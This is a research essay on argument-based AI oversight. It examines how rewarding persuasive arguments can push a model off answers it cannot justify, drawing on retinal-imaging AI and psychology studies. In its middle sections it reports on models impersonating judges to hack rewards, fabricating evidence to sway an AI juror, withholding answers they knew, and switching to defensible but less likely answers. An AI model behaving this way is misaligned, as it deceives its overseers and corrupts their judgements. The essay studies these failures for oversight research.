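# Argument-based oversight and the penalty on knowledge a model cannot articulate

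## What argument-based oversight is, and what it means to know more than one can say

Argument-based oversight is a way of supervising an AI system when the supervisor cannot check its answers directly. The supervisor, called the judge, is a person or weaker model that reads arguments for and against an answer, criticisms of it, or a worked solution that leads to it, and accepts or rejects the answer on that basis. Training usually rewards the system when the judge decides in its favor, which makes similar outputs more common.

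Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain the need for such methods by ranking tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, for a machine to imitate. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. In the hardest tasks, the answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so rewarding whatever looks good fails. It would fail with human experts too. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in 2019, imagine a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Arguments might help because checking one step is often much easier than finding the whole answer. A beginner at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but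 can count the score once two champions have played the game out.

### Four methods

In debate, two models argue before a judge, usually for opposing answers. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, both models see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge considers only the line of dispute that two well-matched opponents chose, rather than every consideration. Debate relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

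In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer before the judge, with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used consultancy as the baseline for debate, and its expert argued for the correct answer only half the time, by design. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used an "open" version, in which the model argues for an answer it produced itself. Only a model that chooses its own answer can switch to one that is easier to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses consultancy to simulate reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings. That would make consultancy the closest of these methods to existing practice.

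A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer. The judge reads it alongside the answer and can check the parts the critic points to instead of searching the whole answer. Elasky and colleagues note that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critics sometimes report flaws that do not exist.

Prover-verifier games train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from deceptive ones, the prover trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats. The aim is legibility, which means how reliably a judge can tell correct from incorrect output by reading it. Elasky and colleagues contrast this aim with that of debate, which is supposed to settle whether a conclusion is true.

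### A cue that eye doctors did not know of

All four methods reward a model for what it can present to a judge, but some knowledge is hard to present. Tacit knowledge shows in good judgement or performance, but its holder cannot state or justify it in words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, had human skills in mind.

A neural network supplies an unusually clear case. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The paper appeared in a journal the following year. The networks could estimate age, blood pressure and smoking status, and they could tell men from women. For sex the AUC was 0.97. This measure has a plain meaning: take one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, both at random,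 and the network will rate the man's as the more likely to be male 97 times in 100. (It does not mean that 97% of single verdicts were right, although some later papers report it that way.)

In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs, one male and one female, and asked them to pick the male eye. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance or than people who had never studied a retina.

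Other teams have found the cue with other networks, so it is real, but its strength varies between groups of patients. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93, with 86.5% of individual predictions correct. The network was still correct on 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed clinical population.

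It is harder to establish what the networks use in the image. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that mattered most, which for sex were mainly the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks that the team trained for the purpose, not from the network that scored 0.97. Korot and colleagues suspect that the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, also matters, because accuracy was 85.4% in eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% in eyes with disease there. Both findings only concern regions of the eye. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* that a heat map shows which region a network uses but not which feature within it.

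In a 2023 study, the same group studied heat maps and artificially exaggerated "male" and "female" retinas, wrote down 14 guesses about what differed, and tested the guesses on fresh photographs. Nine passed a first test and five passed a second. Male eyes had longer vessels with more nodes and branches, more vessel coverage in one quadrant of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. About fifteen minutes of training on these features raised the ophthalmologists' score to 65.9%. The doctors were choosing between a male and a female photograph, so their score is fairly comparable to an AUC, although the photographs were different. The trained doctors judged about 66 pairs in 100 correctly, against 97 for the network of Poplin and colleagues. The network that the features came from was weak, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, so the doctors may have learned nearly everything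 that could be learned from it. It is still unknown what else the stronger network detects.

Measurement by hand has closed more of the gap. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, report that a statistical formula combining 42 measurements of the retina, mostly colours and vessel angles, classifies sex correctly in 80.4% of people over 40. They compare this with "97%" for AI, which is again the AUC. The 86.5% reported by Korot and colleagues is a fairer comparison, though it comes from a different population, and it leaves a much smaller gap. Yamashita and colleagues still regard the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive. The knowledge in this example is therefore only partly tacit, since several years of research have put a good part of it into words and numbers. Asking the network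 to explain itself could not have contributed to that work.

But suppose such a network could speak, and had to defend the answer "male" against an opponent defending "female". It could point to the optic disc, but that would only tell the judge where to look. It could also cite the darker rim and the extra vessel branches, which the judge could check. But in Delavari and colleagues' final sample, the male eyes averaged 351 branches and the female eyes 335, with a wide spread in both groups. If the counts follow a bell curve, a man's eye has more branches than a woman's only about 58% of the time. An opponent could usually find some feature that pointed the other way.

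The network's best evidence would be its record of being right. That record is evidence of how reliable the network is in general, not of what is true of this particular eye. In most plans for debate training, the opponent is a copy of the same network and so has the same record. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater can offer only observations and no explanation. They tried a question about slinky springs, whose behaviour could be shown on video but which nobody on the team could easily explain, and afterwards preferred to avoid such questions.

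Nobody needs a debate in the retinal case, because the patient's sex is on record. The worry is about questions of the same kind with no recorded answer.

### What a model believes

To tell whether a model was pushed away from the answer it thought most likely, we need to know its credence in each answer. Credence is the probability that a person or a model gives to an answer. For the retinal network, the natural candidate is the score it gives each photograph. But a high AUC doesn't show that these scores are good probabilities, because AUC depends only on how they rank the photographs. A network can rank photographs very well even if its answers with a score of 0.9 are right only seven times in ten. To be good probabilities, the scores must also be calibrated, which means that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

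A language model has no single output like this for a factual question, so researchers mostly estimate its credence in one of three ways.

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and count how often each answer comes up. When the answer is a single letter or word, they can read its probability directly from the model's output. Both methods measure the model's tendency to give an answer. That tendency shifts with the wording of the question, and training can make a model repeat one answer every time without making that answer more likely to be true. If training has taught the model to give defensible answers, the count will show the defensible answer but not the belief it displaced.

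Overseers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This is easy and works with any chatbot, but the percentage is subject to the same training pressures as the rest of the model's output. A model that was rewarded for sounding sure may report high percentages for that reason.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a question. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether a given answer is correct. Probes are attractive here because they don't depend on what the model says. But a probe usually has to be trained on questions with known answers, and oversight is hard where those aren't available. A probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as what most people would say. And it can find information that the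 model carries but never uses in answering, which it would be odd to call a belief.

None of the three is good enough to rely on alone. The most informative design takes several measurements both before and after training, because a change in the stated answer with no change in the probe's reading suggests something different from a change in both.

The notion of credence separates three situations that are easily confused. A model may give an answer high credence but state a different one, or none. It may state the answer but be unable to explain why, as the retinal network would. Or it may state the answer and give reasons that played no part in producing it. For example, a chatbot attached to the retinal network might draw on the research to explain every verdict of "male" by the number of vessel branches, when the network's score depended on something else. This explanation might well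 persuade the judge, and the verdict itself might well be right.

A reward for arguments directly endangers only the unexplained answer. A model that invents reasons avoids this risk, since a correct answer with a made-up argument still earns the reward, but the argument gives the judge no evidence of how the model reached its answer. The unstated answer could result from the training, because a model that has learned to give the defensible answer may still hold its old credence internally.

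### The question

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes described the goal of this line of research as knowing everything the model knows, but said that debate is bad at extracting rules of thumb supported only by their success on past data. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters trained to the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, would be about as strong as systems trained with no safety measures. Tacit knowledge puts both goals in doubt. A model rewarded for winning arguments may shift towards the answer it can best defend and away from the one to which it assigns the highest probability. The articulation penalty is any accuracy lost through this shift.

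Two other losses resemble this one, but neither involves a model giving up a belief because it lacks an argument for it. A model may get fewer answers right because readable solutions are harder to produce, even when it could defend every answer it believes. Or it may keep its correct answer but fail to convince the judge, so that only the judge is wrong.

For an articulation penalty to arise, three things must hold.

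- Knowledge must outrun argument. There have to be questions on which the model's credence is a better guide to the truth than the best case it can put to this judge. The judge matters here as well as the model: fifteen minutes of training gave the ophthalmologists grounds for a verdict that they had lacked.
- The reward must follow the argument. If the trainers can check the answer against a record, or if the judge gives due weight to a belief that comes without reasons, the model has less to gain by switching.
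- Training must move the answer. The model has to be free to choose what it defends, and the reward has to change that choice and not only the quality of the defence. Under the plan of Irving and colleagues the debate itself can stop after the opening answers once training is over, so a user would receive the changed answer without any argument that might show why it had changed.

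## How a reward for convincing arguments can change the answer given

A short calculation shows when a reward for arguments would change a model's answer. Give each possible answer two numbers: p, the model's credence in it, and v, the probability that the judge accepts the best case the model can make for it. The trainers pay partly for correctness and partly for acceptance, and w is the share that goes to correctness. The expected reward for defending an answer is then

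w × p + (1 − w) × v.

In an invented example, a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A a credence of 0.7 and B a credence of 0.3, but the judge accepts the case for A only 45% of the time and the case for B 55% of the time. The model's credences are calibrated, so A is correct on 70% of such questions. The model is in roughly the same position as the retinal network, which is usually right about a patient's sex but can offer little evidence for its answer.

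If w = 0, only acceptance pays. Defending A earns 0.45 and defending B earns 0.55, so the model does best to argue for B every time, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. A pays better only if

0.7w + 0.45(1 − w) > 0.3w + 0.55(1 − w),

which means that w/(1 − w) must exceed (0.55 − 0.45)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.25, so w must exceed 0.2. At exactly 0.2, both answers earn 0.50.

The threshold depends on B's lead with the judge and A's lead in credence, which also limits the loss of accuracy. At w = 0.5, the model never benefits from giving up more credence than it gains in acceptance, so a 10-point lead with the judge could lower its accuracy by at most 10 points. This limit disappears as w approaches zero.

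### Tasks with no answer key

Trainers can reward correctness only where they can check it, so even a weight of 0.2 can be hard to arrange. On a task with no answer key, w is zero. Trainers could check a random quarter of the answers at great expense, which would have the same effect on average as w = 0.25, as long as the model could not tell which answers they would check. Checking answers in another field instead is less promising, because a model could learn to give its most probable answer only in that field and keep giving its most defensible answer on the original task.

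In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) deliberately set w to zero. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it based only on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, using the answer key only to measure accuracy. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. When they added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up for much longer. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%. Without the answer key, trainers would not have seen accuracy peak and could not have known when to stop training.

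This is only indirect evidence of an articulation penalty. Nobody measured the model's credences, and the model had learned tricks that could support any answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions from the model trained without a critic contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Such tricks remove the pressure to answer correctly, but they don't favour B over A.

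Training also works more gradually than the threshold suggests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why models trained on human ratings come to agree with users' false beliefs. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward responses. Suppose the untrained model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, and that w = 0. B's share rises to 54% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 50. If the untrained model had answered B only 1% of the time, B's share would be about 3% at β = 10 and 60% at β = 50. So a model that already answers consistently is likely to change little under mild training, but strong training can still change its usual answer.

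### The same incentive in earlier theory

Economists described a similar problem before anyone trained models to debate. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) gives an example in which an adviser knows what two projects are worth, and a decision-maker can accept the adviser's recommendation or refuse it. Project 1 is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances, and project 2 is worth either 4 or 6. Both people gain the same amount from a project. If the decision-maker refuses, she keeps something worth, say, 5.25, and the adviser gets nothing.

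Suppose the adviser always recommended the better project. Recommending project 1 would then prove that it was worth 7, but recommending project 2 would prove only that it was worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, so she would reject it. In equilibrium she always accepts project 1 and accepts project 2 one time in four. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser can recommend project 1 and get 1 for certain, or recommend project 2 and have a one-in-four chance of 4. These options are equally good for him, and he recommends project 1, the worse project, 40% of the time.

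Here the adviser sometimes recommends the worse project, even though he wants the decision-maker to have the better one, and she reasons perfectly and knows exactly what he is doing. So the problem can't be blamed on a judge who accepts B too readily, as it could in the two-answer calculation. Che and colleagues also show that when communication involves pandering, she would do better to let him decide. That is little help to people who ask for arguments because they are unsure whether to trust the model.

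Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose to measure a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, the one that wins when w = 0. In their simplest model, debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge who weighs them correctly but has limited patience. Suppose a claim is true only if several facts all hold, each with a 50% chance, and that they do all hold. If one debater has time to reveal them all, the true answer wins. If there is time for all but one, the judge's final belief is one half. Debaters get a higher reward the closer their answer is to that belief, so both do best to answer "one half", although both know that the claim is true. They could state any of the facts, but the debate is too short to state them all.

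### Four responses to the reward

So far the model could only choose between two answers with fixed values of p and v. A real model has more options, and different options leave different evidence.

A model is **switching** when it argues for B although it thinks A is more likely. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models debating subjective questions tended to favour the judge's side. The same models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had believed beforehand, which would work against switching. These questions have no correct answers, so the loss of accuracy from switching is unknown.

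To test for this, researchers could keep the question the same but tell the model that the judge has just learned a fact that makes the case for A easier to accept. If the model returns to A, it had switched, because a model that had lost the knowledge could not return to it. But a model that gives defensible answers out of habit might also stay with B, and then researchers would have to look at its activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its activations long before its written reasoning revealed it. If the activations clearly indicated A and the model then argued for B, that would be good evidence of a switch. However, this gap between activations and written reasoning was clearest on easy recall questions. On hard questions, which are the ones that need oversight, the model mostly seemed to work out the answer as it wrote.

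**Hedging or abstaining.** The model gives a vague answer or none. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) studies a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.6 for λ = 1.5. With an answer key, the model in the example would state A, since its credence in A is 0.7. If a judge's verdict replaces the key, v takes the place of p. Since v is below 0.6 for both answers, the model does best to say "I don't know".

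Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, produced this effect with a judge that read only questions and answers, not arguments. They trained a Llama model to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The judge was so strict that it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct. The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions and declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the questions it had declined correctly. Forcing an answer in this way distinguishes withheld knowledge from lost knowledge. The overall accuracy and abstention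 rates had not revealed the problem.

This took very little training. With a more lenient grader, reversing the verdicts on those twelve answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. A model can therefore learn that a whole kind of answer is poorly rewarded, without estimating v for each new question.

**Keeping the answer and inventing reasons.** If made-up support lifts the acceptance of A from 45% to above 55%, the reward no longer favours switching answers. The model's accuracy stays at 70%, but inventing support would also work for a false answer. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) isolated this behaviour by having models always play the prosecutor in historical London trials, with a set list of evidence. The models were rewarded almost entirely for raising an AI juror's belief in guilt. When the juror began sceptical,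 invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

To find out whether the models knew they were making things up, Wei and colleagues asked the model, outside its role, whether each false claim was true. A model that rejected a claim it had used in court had deceived the juror, while one that accepted the claim was mistaken. Both happened, and the models got worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on. Researchers therefore have to ask at several stages of training, or they will mistake a model's growing confusion for honesty.

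A debater that argues accurately still has some choice in what it reports. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) add a hidden aim to the debater's reward, much as acceptance is added to correctness above. They show that the debater can use this choice to serve the hidden aim even when the protocol secures a correct verdict.

**Using capacity on presentation.** Here p itself falls, because producing a readable case leaves less capacity for finding the answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor is better informed, but the research suffers. They call this overjustification. They prove that when people rate a system but see only part of what it does, and their ratings lead it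 away from the best behaviour, the system overjustifies, looks better than it is, or both.

Separating the job of solving a problem from the job of presenting the solution can reveal this loss. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve school mathematics problems and another to rewrite the solutions so that a weaker model could check them. Together they got 56.9% right, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. The single model's loss therefore seems to come from presenting solutions rather than from missing knowledge, since accuracy barely changed when another model did the rewriting. Kim and Lee note another possible cause, that the single model had no room to reason before it began its proof. They also rewarded the rewriter for keeping the solver's answer and did not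 test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, so the result does not show that all those answers could be defended.

### When no penalty arises

The simplest case is a judge who accepts true answers more readily than false ones. If v is higher for A than for B, even by 0.51 to 0.49, A gets the higher reward at every w. Something like this probably held early in the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, when a reward for acceptance alone was still raising accuracy. Accuracy later declined, which suggests that training can destroy the link between truth and acceptance that it depends on.

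A judge could also give weight to a bare statement of confidence. Suppose the probability of acceptance is a weighted average, with weight k on the model's stated credence and the rest on its argument. If the model states its credences honestly, A wins when 0.7k + 0.45(1 − k) exceeds 0.3k + 0.55(1 − k), which happens when k exceeds 0.2. The judge's trust then favors the answer the model thinks is more likely, as an answer key would. But honesty is a large assumption, because a model rewarded for acceptance would do better to claim 99% confidence in B. Scoring rules that give honest probabilities the highest expected reward can remove that incentive, but they require checking answers against the truth at some point.

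When trainers have an answer key, they can reward correctness first. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the condition that any correct solution must receive a higher reward than any incorrect one, however convincing. A model that knows the answer then has no reason to abandon it, but a model that is unsure may still have one. In one version of the reward, a correct solution receives the verifier's score and an incorrect one receives a fixed minimum, here taken as zero. Suppose the model has credence 0.7 in answer A and 0.3 in answer B, and the verifier would score them 0.45 and 0.55. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315 for A and 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 for B, so the model does best to give A. But if the credences were 0.55 and 0.45 and the scores 0.3 and 0.6, the expected reward would be 0.165 for A and 0.27 for B,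 and the model would do best to switch to B.

### What a better judge changes

One might hope that better judges will solve the problem. The table shows how the threshold changes with v when the credences stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Judge | v for A | v for B | A pays best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.45 | 0.55 | w is above 0.20 |
| Better judge, A can be argued | 0.65 | 0.35 | always |
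| Better judge, A cannot be argued | 0.30 | 0.70 | w is above 0.50 |
| Perfect judge of stated evidence, A cannot be argued | 0 | 1 | w is above 0.71 |

A better judge removes the penalty if there are good reasons for A that the original judge failed to follow, but can make things worse if the model cannot put its grounds for A into words. In that case, the evidence that can be stated favours B, and a judge who weighs it well will choose B more reliably than one who is half guessing. In the retinal case, if a man's eye has few vessel branches, a careful judge would count them correctly and give the wrong verdict.

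A better judge can still help without hearing any argument for A if the case for B contains a mistake the judge can spot. But that also depends on someone being able to say what is wrong with B.

A stricter judge isn't necessarily better either. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who accepts a model's claim only after it passes a series of checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may explain a step badly or the person may make a mistake. If each round goes well 95% of the time, the paper guarantees only about a 60% chance that a true claim will survive ten rounds. Strictness can also change what the model learns to do. In Wei and colleagues' trials, the smaller model ended up inventing evidence in 73% of its cases with a neutral juror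 and in nearly all of them with a sceptical one.

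## What happens to people's judgement when they must give reasons

An articulation penalty can exist only if some knowledge can't be put into arguments, and philosophers have long described such knowledge in people. In a 1945 lecture called *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult rules well or badly, so if consulting them well meant consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it, as when a witty person makes good jokes without having a recipe for them.

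Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed the conclusion in 2001, arguing that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle does know a fact, which is that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. But the rider may be able to pick out that fact only by demonstration ("like this"), which would not help a judge who has asked for an argument. A bigger limitation is that Ryle's regress shows only that skilled people need not state their reasons before they act. They might still find good ones afterwards, when a judge asks.

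Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His main example was that people can recognise a friend's face among a thousand strangers but usually cannot say how. He added that police can draw out some of this knowledge by giving a witness pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from, so how much people can tell depends partly on how they are asked. He also thought that people rely on such details without attending to them, and that attending to them can disrupt what they are doing, as when a pianist starts thinking about his fingers.

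In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins objected to treating all tacit knowledge as one thing. Some knowledge goes unsaid only because people keep it secret, assume the listener already has it, or don't realise it matters. In the 1970s Collins had followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from published papers alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Other knowledge is harder to convey in words. Physicists can write down the equations for balancing a bicycle, but no rider can use them. Collins also thought nobody knows how to write down what drivers learn by living among the other drivers of a city.

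Better questions or more time should recover knowledge that merely went unsaid, so only knowledge that cannot be put into words would cause a lasting penalty in oversight. It is often hard to tell which kind a skill involves until someone has seriously tried to write it down.

### Rules that people learn but cannot state

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that looked random but followed hidden rules about which letter could come after which. He then told them there were rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They got nearly four in five right, although they could say little about the rules. Reber later reported that people who had looked for the rules while memorising did worse than those who had only memorised. Other laboratories have often failed to find that difference.

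It is also unclear whether these people really could not say what they knew. In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked participants to underline the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The underlined parts, treated as rules, were enough to account for the participants' accuracy. The participants may have learned only which pairs of letters were common, which is fairly easy to report if someone asks in the right way.

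A 1989 experiment by Mathews and colleagues is closer to argument-based oversight. Learners told partners who had never seen any of the strings how to sort them. The partners did better than chance but worse than the learners, so the learners could put much of their knowledge into words, but not all of it.

### Reasons that come after the choice

People who cannot state their reasons for a judgement don't always admit it. In the best-known experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by features of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

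Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons apply a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than remembering how they decided. Their reports are therefore accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own views and changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

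The evidence is uneven. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that in many published experiments people's reports were unrelated to their behaviour, partly because the researchers had not mentioned any correlation. When they wrote to the researchers to check, only three still had usable data, and all three correlations were close to zero. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks have also offered another reading of the stockings study, arguing that position probably affected choices through the order in which shoppers looked. If the last pair really did seem finer to the touch, a shopper who cited its fineness was reporting the immediate cause correctly.

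Either way, the shoppers chose first and explained afterwards, like a model that keeps its answer and invents reasons for it. An articulation penalty arises only if searching for reasons changes the choice.

### Jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that people agreed less with experts when they analysed the reasons for their preferences. They gave 49 students five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about an unrelated decision. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' was 0.11 for those who gave reasons and 0.55 for those who did not. In a second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, analysing reasons and rating every feature of every course each moved choices away from expert opinion.

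The proposed mechanism closely resembles switching. Some qualities of a jam, such as its chunkiness, are easy to name. If those qualities weren't why someone first liked a jam, listing them may lead that person to like whichever jam the list supports. These students moved towards judgements they could make a good case for, even though nobody was rewarding them for a good case.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, gives some reasons for caution. The students may have been trying to look consistent, since their ratings closely matched their stated reasons. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so their memories of the flavours could have blurred by then. In an early version of the experiment, participants who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed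 with the experts more, but there were only five of them.

Expert opinion is also an odd standard for what a student likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse and might even be better informed. They therefore had students choose a poster to take home and asked some weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Students who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied. This is better evidence of harm because it does not rely on anyone else's taste.

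### Describing a face

Researchers have tested Polanyi's own example most thoroughly. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. Those who described him were later about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories that had registered their plans in advance. Participants watched the 44-second film, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and then looked at eight photographs.

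The protocol mistakenly put a 20-minute crossword after the description instead of before it. In that order, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. Twenty-two of the laboratories then ran the intended order, with the crossword first and the description just before the line-up. Describing the robber now lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points, with a drop in every laboratory.

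However, the robber was in every line-up, so people who had only become more reluctant to pick anyone would also have scored worse. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes added line-ups without him in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. Describing the robber made people more cautious whether they did it immediately or later, but only a later description made them worse at telling him from other men. After a later description, correct identifications fell from 62% to 38%, while the rate of picking an innocent suspect fell only from 9% to 7%.

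*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) retested the effect of a late description with 2,000 people and a new film. Among young adults, correct identifications fell from 60% to 44% and false ones from 5.6% to 3.1%, but the team found no significant loss in the ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. If guilty and innocent suspects were equally common, a young witness who picked a suspect would have been right about 92% of the time without a description and 93% with one. The evidence is strong that describing a face makes people less willing to pick someone, much as a strict judge can teach a model to hedge, but it is less certain that describing a face damages recognition itself.

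In their last experiment, Wilson and colleagues put readers in the judge's position by giving the descriptions to 128 people who had not seen the film and asking them to find the robber among eight photographs. With descriptions written immediately after the film, 14% succeeded, compared with 3% for late descriptions and about 13% expected from guessing. In an earlier experiment, witnesses who had written immediate descriptions identified the robber 52% of the time. The comparison is rough because those witnesses had only six photographs but could also answer "not present". Even so, the witnesses knew much more than a judge could learn from their words.

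### Choosing what one can defend

Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) examined two ways that adding an option can change what people choose. Suppose a shopper is torn between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. The shop then adds a third camera that costs as much as the expensive one but takes worse pictures. People now choose the better camera more often, even though nobody would buy the third, because it has a new argument in its favour: it clearly beats another option. An option also gains when it becomes the compromise between two extremes. Simonson found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

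This resembles the two-answer calculation, since the case for an option improves while its merits stay the same. But no camera is the correct choice, so the experiments cannot measure lost accuracy. The effect of adding a useless third option may also be limited to a fairly narrow range of cases. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found in 2014 that it mostly vanished when people saw pictures of the options instead of numbers.

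In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that whether an audience improves people's judgement depends on the audience. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards its view. People who learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a view tend to defend it. Self-critical thinking is most likely when people know before forming an opinion that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, care about how people reached their answers and have a legitimate reason to ask. Training a model against a judge satisfies some of these conditions, but the judge's views soon become predictable when the same judge scores thousands of answers.

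Even extra effort can make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects of accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations. *Do the Right Thing* found, in a simulated meeting with real advertising staff, that accountability could lead staff to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate.

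### Answering for the process or for the result

An organisation can hold people to account for how they reached an answer or for whether it was right. In many early experiments, people did better when they were judged on their process. Those judged on results tended, for instance, to stick with failing investments. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks where the researchers knew the answers.

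Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received the same training and were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating. The other half came from trained raters, who read the forecasters' written reasoning but did not see their probabilities.

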